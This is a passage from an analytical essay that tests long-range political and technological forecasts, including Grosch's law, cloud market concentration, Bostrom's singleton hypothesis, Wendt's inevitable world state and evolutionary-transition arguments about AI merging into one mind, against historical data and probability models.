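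Even the law's success within groups is doubtful. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found no economies of scale, so twice the money bought about twice the power. *Computer hardware performance* reached the same conclusion in 1989 for mainframes and the largest minicomputers sold from 1981 to 1985. Errors in measuring power might explain some of the disagreement. When researchers estimate how cost depends on power, these errors make cost seem to rise more slowly than it does, which looks like an economy of scale. The effect is strongest among machines of similar power, because the errors are large compared with the real differences between them. The Shape of Code reports that critics found artifacts of this general kind in the later studies, and describes the public data as too sparse to settle the question.

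Grosch never conceded. In his column he argued that a cheap minicomputer runs out of work almost at once unless its owner adds disks, printers and software, which make it expensive again. He was right that buyers should count the cost of the whole system. But he also attributed the law's success to programmers, who keep part of any new computing power to play with, and said that most of the power of even the cleverest machines would be wasted. Price lists cannot refute the law if it applies only to useful work and nobody measures that work.

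The line on Grosch's scrap paper described the machines that existed by 1950, and by Popper's standards it was a trend. People who planned an industry around it assumed that future small computers would be built like the existing ones, only smaller. Nobody had to list that as a condition, because no other kind of small computer existed.

### The cloud

In 2005 the writer Nicholas Carr revived the forecast in an article called "The End of Corporate Computing". Carr recalled ten years later on his blog, Rough Type, that he had argued computing was "fated to become a utility", and that many big technology companies and their customers considered the idea laughable. The following year Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet. Companies now spend enormous sums on such services. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that they spent $168 billion in the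 third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. These were the largest providers:

| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

SpaceX had another 3 percent, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 percent each. The sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration that would be 10,000 for a monopoly, is nearly 1,400 here, about the same as for a market split equally among seven companies. The market has three large firms and many small ones, rather than Greenberger's one or two dominant firms. The three are also not steadily absorbing the rest. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 61 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. A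 forecast that extended this trend would have been wrong within a year, because the 2026 figures add up to about 61 percent again.

Centralization came back for different reasons than Grosch gave. A cloud data center contains thousands of ordinary microprocessors, and none of its computers has to be large. The Shape of Code attributes today's economies of scale to bulk discounts and to spreading fixed costs over many machines. Sharing also helps with the busy hours that worried Greenberger. If customers' needs rise and fall independently, a provider with 100 similar customers needs only about a tenth as much spare capacity per customer as a company running its own computers, because some customers are quiet while others are busy.

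These savings shrink as a provider grows, however. Going from 1 customer to 100 eliminates 90 percent of the spare capacity needed per customer, but going from 100 to 10,000 eliminates only another 9 percent of the original amount. Under Grosch's law the gains from merging never stopped growing, whereas an already large cloud provider has much less to gain from doubling in size. This may be one reason several providers have survived.

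The return to central computing is also only partial. Greenberger wrote that three cents would buy about 30,000 additions or similar operations on a large computer. A phone now does that many in at most a few hundred-thousandths of a second, and billions of people own one. His date was also too early. In 2000, about 42 percent of American households had internet access, while about 94 percent had a telephone, and most households online connected through their own computer.

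Whether sharing a computer saves money depends on how the cost of processing compares with the costs of communication and of the staff who keep the machines running. In the 1960s processors were so expensive that sharing one seemed worthwhile. The microprocessor made processing cheap while telephone lines were still slow, so people bought their own computers. Fast internet connections later made distance matter much less, and companies found it convenient to have someone else maintain the machines. In 1990 a forecaster could have extrapolated from twenty years of decentralization and concluded, with as much evidence as Grosch had, that the central computer had no future.

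Greenberger was more accurate about who might run the utility. He suggested computer companies, communications companies and big computer users. Amazon was in the last group, as an online shop, before it rented out computers. IBM, which dominated the industry when he wrote, now has about 1 percent of the cloud market.

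## Bostrom's singleton hypothesis and the falling number of political units

The trend behind Bostrom's singleton hypothesis goes back thousands of years, whereas Grosch based his on a handful of calculating machines. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands, and people later formed chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, many of which now belong to regional alliances and international organizations. Bostrom wrote that "extrapolation of this trend points to the creation of a singleton", a world with a single agency at the top.

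Bostrom had other reasons for thinking that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought new technology, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI, could make the whole world governable from one place. He also thought that whoever got far enough ahead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. But he said that cryptography may make strong central control harder as more of life moves online.

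People might also want a singleton because some problems are hard to solve when nobody can make every government comply. Bostrom's examples include arms races with future weapons and a scramble to colonize space that wastes resources everyone could have used. He expected support to grow as such problems became more obvious, and to grow faster after a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations (UN) were both founded after world wars. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) similarly attributes the revival of writing on world government partly to intractable global problems.

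The falling number of political units is weak evidence for a singleton in particular. Governments needed only a treaty to agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They have done much worse on climate change, and that hasn't produced a world government either. People also have reasons to resist a singleton. Bostrom pointed out that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad, whereas today, when one country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate and its rivals can overtake it.

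A singleton might last forever if it could watch everyone and stop every challenge from within. It would then have to form only once for political consolidation to be permanent, though this doesn't make it more likely to form in any given year.

### What would count as a singleton?

A singleton in Bostrom's sense could be a world government, a moral code that everyone enforces, or a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly notice it. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

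The broad definition gives the hypothesis more ways to come true, which makes it more likely but also harder to test. Suppose that in 2300 there are still two hundred governments, and all of them follow the same rules on weapons and space. A supporter and a critic could disagree about whether this is a singleton or just two hundred governments that get along. Bostrom's test is whether a shared code produces coordinated, goal-oriented behavior across the world, but he didn't specify how much coordination is enough or set a date. The discreet machine would be the hardest case to test, because a world that had one might look just like a world that didn't.

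The hypothesis would fail most clearly if people settled space in independent colonies that no single authority could ever control. Unless that or extinction happens, a supporter can always say that the singleton is still to come.

Evidence for one kind of singleton may also be useless for another. A fall in the number of states is some reason to expect a world government, but no reason to expect cultures to converge on the same values. Writers on AI often use "singleton" more narrowly. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* uses it for a single AI system, or the organization controlling it, that monopolizes overwhelming intelligence. The history of chiefdoms has very little bearing on whether such a monopoly will arise.

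### Counting political units

The political scientist Rein Taagepera collected the main estimates of the trend in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). He reports that the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the number of independent political units in the world was fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC and peaked at 600,000 around 1000 BC. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro put the peak at about half a million around 1500 BC and the current number at 193.

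These figures are rough guesses, because nobody counted villages in 1000 BC. For his estimate for about 3200 BC, Taagepera assumed that each family, tribe or village controlled some 100 square kilometers, an area a person could cross in two hours. That gives about 1.3 million units. If each group controlled ten times as much land, the figure would be about 130,000. Even a tenfold error would not change the direction of the trend, because the number of units has fallen about three-thousandfold since Carneiro's peak.

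The choice of starting date matters more. By Carneiro's figures, the number of political units at least tripled between 9000 and 1000 BC as the population grew. A forecaster in 1000 BC with perfect records would have had eight thousand years of evidence that the number was rising.

Carneiro also explained the later fall in the number of political units. In the Amazon forest, where he did fieldwork, villagers who lost a war could move away and clear new land. On the coast of Peru, the fertile valleys had desert on both sides, mountains behind and the sea in front, so the losers had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms conquered one another until states formed. He checked this against other early states and found similar barriers around the Nile and the Valley of Mexico. The Maya and the Olmec didn't fit, so he added two conditions: concentrated food resources and neighbors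 who blocked the way out.

Knowing the mechanism behind a trend helps a critic see where it might stop. Carneiro's mechanism works only if the strong can conquer the weak and the weak can't leave. Nuclear weapons have made conquering a country that has them close to suicidal. Carneiro also told an interviewer in 2005 that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he was right, the process that reduced 600,000 political units to about 200 can't reduce them to one unless someone finds a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. Settlements in space might also give the losers somewhere to go, as the forest once did.

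### Dates for a world state

The sociologist Hornell Hart began this kind of measurement in 1945 by graphing the record sizes of land empires. Later authors extended such curves until only one state was left. Taagepera gives their dates along with his own:

| Author | What the forecast extends | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | Record of historical empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
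| Carneiro (1978) | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera (1997) | Concentration of land | About 3800 |
| Taagepera (1997) | Concentration of population | About 4300 |

These dates are two thousand years apart, partly because they come from different fitted curves. By Carneiro's figures, the number of political units fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in 2005. If it keeps falling by the same percentage each year, it will reach one around the year 4000, but if it keeps falling by the same number each year, about 200, it should have reached one in 2006. A forecaster cannot tell from these two figures alone which curve to use.

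Carneiro was less definite by 2005. He called the trend toward a world state "irresistible", but told an interviewer that "if it happens" it would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

Raoul Naroll's early date depended on his stated assumption that there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union itself to shrink or break up, but it broke up 24 years later. Taagepera remarked that people might have said the same about the British Empire seventy years before Naroll.

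A simple count treats Monaco and China as equals, so Taagepera used an "effective number" of states. For land it is:

N = A² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

A is the world's land area excluding Antarctica, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the areas of individual states. Two states of equal size give a value of 2. One state with 90 percent of the land and ten with 1 percent each give about 1.2, because the large state counts for far more than the others.

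Measured by land area, the effective number of political units fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, then rose to 24 by 1995. Measured by population, it fell to about 5 by AD 100, mostly because China had so many of the world's people, and has had no lasting downward trend since. It was about 5 again after 1800 and 15 in 1995. Population seems the better measure because a world government has to govern people, and by population the world was about three times as divided in 1995 as in the time of the Han and Roman empires. Taagepera could still fit a falling curve to the whole five thousand years, but only because the number fell in the first three thousand.

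Taagepera also pointed out that the largest empires set their size records partly by acquiring nearly empty land, such as steppe, desert and tundra. States have now claimed almost all such land, so a state could set a new record only by absorbing other states, through conquest or agreement. Popper accused historicists of forgetting that trends depend on conditions. The availability of empty land was one of the conditions behind this trend, and it no longer holds. Taagepera, who wrote that "extrapolation is not prediction," took this into account.

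A hasty reading of UN membership could suggest the opposite trend, toward more political units. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has had 193 since 2011. If membership kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass 1,100 by 2100. Nobody expects this, and no country has joined since South Sudan. The increase also overstates the number of new states, because Italy, Sweden and Switzerland were already independent in 1945 but joined later. Still, dozens of colonies became independent, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up into more than twenty countries.

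*Global State Formation*, a paper from a research institute at the University of California, Riverside, argues that decolonization has only masked the trend. It notes that each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and that international organizations have multiplied. This is a fair defense of the long trend, since Taagepera's curve for land gives about 29 effective states in 1995 and the actual figure was 24, which means the world was still slightly more concentrated than the curve implied. But if the number of states can rise for seventy years without disturbing the trend, the trend is nearly useless for forecasting the next seventy.

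Most people who study the trend closely don't call a single world state inevitable. Chase-Dunn, Anderson and Turchin (2005) wrote in a research proposal that the trend "will probably eventually" produce one. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, from the same institute, adds that this may take a very long time. No existing state is large enough to replace the United States as the leading power, and the forces that might unite the world seem fairly weak. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used 289 archaeological cases to predict future political integration, and their subtitle calls this "archaeomancy", or divination by archaeology.

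### Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international relations scholar Alexander Wendt (2003) defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. It could leave culture, economic policy and even national armies to its members, as long as they could no longer decide on their own to go to war. He guessed that it would emerge within a hundred years, but said that his argument did not depend on the date.

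Wendt thought two forces were at work. Countries have no authority above them to protect them, so they compete to develop better weapons, and wars between equals become more and more destructive. People and nations also want others to recognize them as having rights. Fukuyama had used the same idea from Hegel to explain why people demand democracy, but his history ends with many separate states. Wendt thought it could not end there, because a foreign government could still kill people without having to answer to them. He expected five stages:

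1. **A system of states.** No state recognizes another's right to exist, and the strong conquer the weak.
2. **A society of states.** States recognize one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. **World society.** States settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help a country that a rogue state attacks.
4. **Collective security.** States defend one another, but any of them can withdraw and rearm.
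5. **A world state.** The duty to respect and defend others becomes one that a central authority can enforce.

Wendt argues that each stage has a weakness that only a later stage can fix. The world may slip back to an earlier stage, but the old problem will then return, along with the same reasons to move forward.

Wendt called the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in the argument. Great powers have little to gain from it, since they can already protect themselves and do much as they like. He answered that small countries and terrorist groups will get increasingly destructive weapons, until even great powers would rather submit to a common authority than live with the threat. But that depends on which weapons people invent and who can afford them. If cheap defenses improve faster than cheap weapons, the great powers can keep refusing to submit. Wendt also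 admitted that nuclear deterrence might lead states to prefer a permanent standoff. Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, which helps his argument, but they also make the countries that own them much harder to absorb.

Wendt compared the process to the growth of an embryo. A kitten doesn't try to become a cat, but it will become one unless it falls ill or dies. We know this from watching many kittens grow up, but we have only one world to observe. Popper raised the same problem with his example of the caterpillar. Wendt acknowledged it and suggested studying the world's history so far, how existing states formed within their regions, and computer simulations.

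The regional histories are probably the best test, since there are several of them, but their outcomes differ. China broke up and reunited many times. Western Europe has not been united under one government for more than a few years since Rome lost control of it in the fifth century, although its states fought one another constantly and their weapons kept improving.

The number of states is a poor test of Wendt's theory. He counts the fall from Carneiro's 600,000 political units as evidence for a world state. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, a talk at Hiram College, Wendt (2015) also counts the rise since 1945 as evidence, arguing that colonies were fighting for recognition and that nations have to be recognized as equals before they will join a larger union. That may well be true, but if a fall and a rise both support the theory, the number of states can't count against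 it. In the same talk, he dated the 600,000 to five thousand years ago, about two thousand years earlier than Carneiro had, and predicted a world state in "100 or 200 years".

His other evidence was easier to check. He said that the European Union looked set to consolidate further, even in defense. A year later, British voters chose to leave it. Its remaining members have cooperated more closely on defense since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so he was partly right, but each still decides for itself whether to go to war.

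### Shannon's objection

Wendt had made his name by arguing that world politics is largely what states make of it. This is the central idea of constructivism, which explains international relations by people's ideas and identities as well as by their weapons and wealth. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) accused him of abandoning constructivism by treating a world state as inevitable. Shannon argued that if people can choose how to see one another, a world state is possible but not inevitable, and history can go backward as well as forward.

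Wendt had anticipated the objection. He wrote that human choices matter on every path to a world state and that nothing forces people to choose a particular path at any given moment, although the end state is fixed. In a reply to Shannon in the same journal, he added that people's choices move the process forward, and that people can be expected to choose rationally as the structure around them changes.

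G. A. Cohen defended Marxism in much the same way. Wendt's version has the same weakness, because its prediction depends on evidence about what people will choose. Wendt has to show that in every generation, and after every setback, enough people will prefer equal recognition under a world authority to national independence. But many people seem to want recognition for their nation so that outsiders can't overrule it.

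E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* raises a related problem for Kant, Marx and Wendt. Under path dependence, early events determine which later outcomes remain possible. If political institutions develop this way, it is a mistake to assume that all paths lead to the same outcome.

Wendt openly acknowledged that believing such a theory could change how people act. He recommended that governments join in early and "get the best deal" they can, which would make a world state more likely. He also warned that people might use the theory to justify forcing history along, even by war, and cited Nazism and Bolshevism as examples of what teleological faith had done. People can also justify risking war for a world state without thinking one inevitable. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who believed that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war,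 wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept one, even at the risk of war.

### A forecast that needs no discoveries

A better argument for the singleton hypothesis is that a singleton is an absorbing state, one that the world can enter but never leave. This argument doesn't depend on the trend. Some writers on AI assume it. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, writes that multipolar situations can become singletons "but singletons are always stable", because a singleton would have the motive and the means to suppress any rival.

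If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a singleton forms, the chance that one has formed within a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, and it approaches certainty after that. The forecaster doesn't have to foresee any of the steps that lead to it.

But the result changes a great deal with small changes in the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2% chance a year, and a singleton lasts forever | 87% within 100 years, and near certainty eventually |
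| The 2% chance itself shrinks by 1% each year | 87% that one ever forms |
| The 2% chance itself shrinks by 5% each year | 33% that one ever forms |
| 2% chance a year, but also a 0.5% chance a year of extinction | 80% that one ever forms |
| 2% chance a year, but a singleton has a 1% chance a year of breaking up | A singleton exists about two thirds of the time |

The historical record as a whole doesn't support a 2 percent annual chance of a singleton. If the chance had been that high since the first states formed about five thousand years ago, a singleton would almost certainly exist already. A record that long without one suggests a chance below about 0.06 percent a year, or at most about 6 percent over the next century. A forecaster can reply that only recent decades count, because nobody could have governed the whole world before modern communications and weapons. That is reasonable,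 and with a 2 percent annual chance since 1945, there would still have been about a one in five chance of getting this far without a singleton. But this reply assumes that new technology has made a singleton much easier to form. Future technology could make it harder again, so the forecast still depends on how knowledge grows.

If the yearly chance of a singleton forming starts at 2 percent and shrinks by 5 percent a year, the yearly chances add up to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The probability that a singleton ever forms is then about 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, and nearly all of that falls in the first century. The probability approaches certainty only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. The chance might shrink, without reaching zero in any year, because weak countries find cheap ways to defend themselves, because cryptography improves as Bostrom suggested, or because governments get better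 at uniting against whoever is ahead.

Even "near certainty eventually" is compatible with an extremely long wait. Suppose the chance that a singleton forms, if none has formed yet, is 2 percent in the first year, 1 percent in the second, and 2/n percent in year n. These chances add up to infinity, so a singleton is bound to form eventually. But it would take about 600 trillion years to reach even odds, tens of thousands of times the age of the universe.

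**Whether a singleton can end.** If a singleton has a 2 percent chance of forming in any year and a 1 percent chance of breaking up, one exists 2/(2 + 1), or about 67 percent, of the time in the long run. Singletons last a hundred years on average, with average gaps of fifty. Taagepera found that large states typically stay above half their greatest size for about 130 years, and that this has not changed in five thousand years. If singletons broke up at the corresponding rate, about 0.5 percent a year, one would exist about 79 percent of the time. They might well last longer, because many empires fell to foreign rivals and a singleton would have none. But other empires fell to rebellions and succession disputes, which a singleton could also face.

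Bostrom's answer is that surveillance and other security technology might prevent such challenges. For a singleton to be permanent, that technology has to stay ahead of everything that rebels, or its own officials, will ever think of. Predicting that it will looks like the kind of claim Popper said nobody could make. One good reply is that a singleton could control research. Popper himself thought that a government could stop scientific progress by closing or controlling laboratories and journals. If a singleton did this thoroughly enough, no discovery would upset it. This is a coherent, if grim, way for a singleton to be an absorbing state, but the singleton would have to choose to control research and keep doing so competently forever.

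Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that nothing can prevent every threat to itself, since the universe will probably become unable to support any agency. The objection is right, but it makes no practical difference to a forecast about the next few thousand years.

The basic calculation assumes that the world either stays as it is or becomes a singleton, but extinction is also an absorbing state. If a singleton has a 2 percent chance of forming each year and extinction has a 0.5 percent chance, the chance that a singleton ever forms is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. Settling space in colonies too far apart for anyone to rule them all would also lower the chance of a singleton, as would any stable multipolar arrangement, which Hoffman treats as a real possibility.

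### Is Bostrom's claim historicist?

Part of Bostrom's argument is historicist in Popper's sense. It identifies a direction in the past, from bands to chiefdoms to states, and infers that this direction leads to a singleton. This part of the argument can support little, because the population figures show that the trend has not advanced for nineteen centuries.

Bostrom's other reasons are mostly conditional. If surveillance improves enough, a singleton becomes easier to form and to keep. If a war shows how dangerous a divided world is, more people may want one. Popper had no objection to predictions of this kind, and researchers can study some of them, for example by looking at what people were willing to give up after earlier wars. Bostrom also imagined conditions under which the trend would fail, which Popper said historicists were unable to do. He claimed no law of history and didn't call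 the outcome inevitable. Popper's critique applies better to Wendt, who offered a much more detailed mechanism but claimed to know the outcome whatever people chose.

Bostrom never explained how he got from his reasons to "more likely true than not", which is a weakness in his argument. Still, the claim isn't extravagant, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A constant chance of 0.07 percent a year would make a singleton slightly more likely than not within a thousand years, but would give only about a 7 percent chance of one in the next hundred. Someone could therefore agree with Bostrom completely and still have little reason to expect a singleton in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

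## The major evolutionary transitions read as a law

Bostrom's trend begins with bands of hunter-gatherers. Other writers start it with the first replicating molecules, roughly four billion years ago. They point out that life has repeatedly combined into larger units, as cells did in animals and insects did in colonies, and some expect competing AI systems to combine into one.

The biology comes from Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*. Their article opens by rejecting the lesson that many readers have drawn from it. They saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and no evidence that lineages do. Still, animals are more complex than bacteria, and they thought a few large changes in how life stores and transmits information might explain this. *Early evolution without a tree of life* summarizes the eight changes they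 listed:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Replicating molecules inside compartments |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
| RNA | DNA and protein |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies, such as those of ants |
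| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Some changes on the list of major transitions, including those that produced DNA, sex and human society, did not merge separate organisms into a new one. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics have complained that the list lacks unity, citing human society as an item that doesn't belong. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use a stricter definition with two conditions. Units that could once reproduce alone must now be able to reproduce only as part of the larger unit, and so little conflict must remain among them that the whole acts as if it had one purpose. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither.

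### From single cells to animals

The closest living relatives of animals are choanoflagellates, single-celled organisms that catch bacteria on a collar of fine projections. Each cell can feed and reproduce by itself. Cavalier-Smith (2017), in *Origin of animal multicellularity*, argues that animals began when cells of this kind stayed together after dividing.

Sticking together was easy, because every cell in a choanoflagellate colony can keep feeding. In an animal, most cells no longer feed or reproduce for themselves, which is a large loss. Cavalier-Smith thinks the ancestors of sponges could bear this loss because their non-feeding cells anchored and supported a bigger body, which filtered more water and caught enough extra food to make up for it.

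The cells had little to compete over because they were genetically almost identical. An animal grows from one fertilized egg, so a skin cell that never becomes an egg or sperm still has its genes passed on by the cells that do. A mutant cell can multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer, but the cancer nearly always dies with the animal, and the next generation starts again from a single cell. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes rare exceptions in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), such as tumors that spread from one dog or Tasmanian devil to another.

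Biologists use a version of Hamilton's rule to work out when natural selection favors helping. Suppose an animal can either help another individual raise B young or raise C young of its own. If its relatedness to the two sets of young is r₁ and r₂, selection favors helping when:

r₁ × B > r₂ × C

Suppose an insect can either help its mother raise three more young or raise two of its own. If the mother has mated with only one male, the insect's relatedness is ½ both to its siblings and to its own young, so helping passes on more of its genes (3 × ½ = 1.5, compared with 2 × ½ = 1). If each sibling has a different father, the insect's relatedness to them is only ¼. Breeding then passes on more of its genes (1, compared with 3 × ¼ = 0.75), even though the colony would produce more young if the insect helped.

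Inside an animal's body both numbers are 1, so whatever produces the most offspring for the body also spreads each cell's genes best. West and colleagues report that the two numbers were equal wherever evolution produced bodies whose cells cannot live apart or insect colonies whose members cannot breed without one another. Groups can also suppress conflict by policing, as honeybee workers do when they destroy eggs laid by other workers.

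### Extending the series to AI

John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, makes the case for a direction in *A Wider Perspective on Evolution*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Units that cooperate can specialize and share the gains, so they can outdo units that work alone. This is as true of molecules and cells as of companies.
2. Free riders take the benefits without contributing, so cooperation stalls until evolution finds an affordable way to stop them.
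3. Each larger unit is more powerful than the last and better at finding such ways.
4. Cooperation will therefore keep spreading until one organization includes all life on the planet.

Stewart expects this organization to include humans, other species and AI, and to have its own goals. He calls it the "obvious" next step, and compares evolution to a chicken egg whose direction of development is clear only to someone who watches the whole egg for long enough.

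The journalist Robert Wright made a similar case in *Nonzero* (2000), using game theory. In a non-zero-sum game, such as trade, both sides can gain. Wright argued that better communication and transport let people play more of these games with more partners, and that societies grow to capture the gains. He thought evolution had done much the same with genes and cells, and that human history was heading toward some kind of global governance. He allowed that a destiny can go unfulfilled, as when a poppy seed ends up on a bagel instead of becoming a poppy.

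Wright's seed and Stewart's egg have the same weakness as Wendt's kitten, because there is only one history of life to watch.

In an essay labeled "wildly speculative", the AI researcher Beren (2026) writes that AI seems to be setting up another major transition, in which separate minds become parts of a "supermind" and perhaps ultimately of a singleton. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren 2026), a talk from the previous December, explains why this did not happen to human empires. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. AI systems may also be able to merge, and to exchange their internal states directly instead of putting them into words.

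Stewart and Beren both offer a mechanism, so their case is stronger than one that only extrapolates a trend. But integration is only one of the trends in the evolutionary record. In the abstract of a 2014 paper, reprinted in New Savanna's *Does Evolution Have a Direction?* (2014), Stewart himself named two great trends in evolution, toward integration and toward diversification. Someone who extrapolated only diversification would forecast ever more kinds of AI.

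### The same transitions with a plural ending

Two researchers at Google and the philosopher Benjamin Bratton draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same biology. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, the result will be plural and social, and will include humans. The two derivations look like this:

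| | Toward one mind (Stewart, Beren) | Toward a society of minds (Evans and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened before | Separate units formed larger cooperating groups | Separate units formed larger cooperating groups |
| Why | Cooperating units outdo units that work alone | Groups can do what no member could |
| Main examples | Cells becoming animals, insects forming colonies | Primate groups, language, writing, law |
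| What becomes of the members | They become parts of a larger agent | They stay distinct and check one another |
| Where it leads | One planetary entity or supermind | Billions of humans and perhaps trillions of AI agents |

The derivations differ on what happens to the members. West and colleagues divide a transition into two steps. Units first form a cooperative group, and the group then becomes an individual. Evans and colleagues' examples stop after the first step. One is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy. The accounting system could do things the scribe couldn't, but he could still have left it and raised a family. The 1995 list includes both animals and human societies, so it contains a precedent for each derivation.

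Neither derivation explains why consolidation should end in a single entity. Cells merged into many separate animals, and natural selection could improve animals' bodies only because there were many of them, some of which left more offspring than others. The nearest thing to worldwide consolidation in the history of life is the genetic code, which nearly all organisms share. But organisms that share it still compete and eat one another, just as companies that share a file format still compete. To get from superminds to a singleton, a forecaster has to add that one supermind defeats or absorbs all the others, and no transition on the list ended that way. Beren partly concedes this, noting that there could be several competing superminds.

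If a law of evolution determined what will become of AI, it couldn't lead both to one mind and to a lasting society of independent minds. The conflict between the two forecasts shows that the history both sides accept isn't enough to establish which is right, and that each side has added an assumption about whether AI systems will stay independent. Either forecast could still be right, but evidence for its assumption has to come from something other than that history.

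Evans and colleagues do offer some evidence from AI. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking before they answer, produce something like a debate among several points of view. Strengthening this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems, and the debate emerged in training that rewarded only correct answers. This is good reason to expect variety inside AI systems. But the debate takes place inside one model, which one developer can own, and Beren's supermind would also contain many specialized minds.

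Rainey derives a third outcome from the same theory, in which humans and AI merge. Suppose every child received an AI derived from those its parents had used. Human-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together, so natural selection could act on the pair. Rainey warns that humans might not control the result. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes and come under the control of the nucleus.

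### Which AI systems meet the conditions?

Biologists' conditions for a transition give different answers for different AI systems:

| AI systems | Can the parts work only as part of the whole? | Is there little conflict among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model with the same aims | No | Probably |
| Models from rival companies | No | No |
| People and the AI they use | No | Not reliably |

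Copies of one AI model come closest to fitting the pattern of the major transitions. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software copies of human brains. An owner could test a copy thoroughly, save it, and run fresh duplicates on short tasks, deleting each before its values had time to change. Copies that accepted deletion for the sake of the group, as body cells in effect do, could work more productively than copies that wanted to survive. Shulman thought groups of such copies, which he called "superorganisms", would overwhelmingly dominate an unregulated market.

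Identical software doesn't guarantee identical interests. Two copies of the same model can bargain against each other, one for a buyer and one for a seller. Relatedness unites the cells of a body because they pass on their genes through the same offspring, whereas an AI system's goals depend on its training and instructions. The relevant question for AI is therefore whether the copies have the same goals and keep them.

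Policing may work better for AI than it has in nature. West and colleagues think it played a limited role in most transitions, partly because the gains from extra policing tend to level off before it suppresses all conflict. Developers don't have to wait for policing to evolve, and they may be able to inspect an AI system's internal states, whereas honeybees can't inspect each other's. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that wasps police most where relatedness is lowest, so unrelated AI systems could perhaps control cheating too. But their owners would first have to agree to inspections, and rival companies have strong reasons to keep their models secret.

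For models from rival companies, a slime mold is probably a better comparison than an animal. When food runs out, single cells gather into one body. Some die forming a stalk, and the rest become spores that scatter and live as single cells again. The cells may be unrelated, so a strain that avoids forming the stalk can benefit from the deaths of others. West and colleagues found that groups formed by gathering have never become permanently multicellular. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* similarly found that cooperation in the fungus *Neurospora* broke down easily when relatedness was low. Beren mentions slime molds as one possible future for AI, in which minds join for a purpose and then separate.

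This evidence also weakens Stewart's argument. He expects the benefits of cooperation to overcome every obstacle eventually, but according to West and colleagues, a greater benefit alone cannot make up for low relatedness in a major transition. A greater benefit can make animals help one another more often without removing the conflicts that keep them separate.

Unrelated partners have merged, however. The first complex cell formed when one kind of microbe took in another, and the two came to reproduce only together. AI systems have no close equivalent so far. Rainey points out that current models mostly persist and receive updates instead of reproducing. He suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system that could be copied to start new companies. Selection might then favor whichever combinations of business and AI produced the most successful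 descendants. That would create a population of rival companies, and nothing in the process requires that only one survive.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that the parts usually become simpler after a transition, since simple parts are easier to control. AI has recently gone the other way. Beren once expected specialized systems to become more important, but now says progress has refuted this, because large general models have become more dominant. This may make a singleton more likely. But if one general model drives out its competitors, nothing has merged, so the history of cells merging into animals is not evidence for that outcome.

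### The lineages that did not merge

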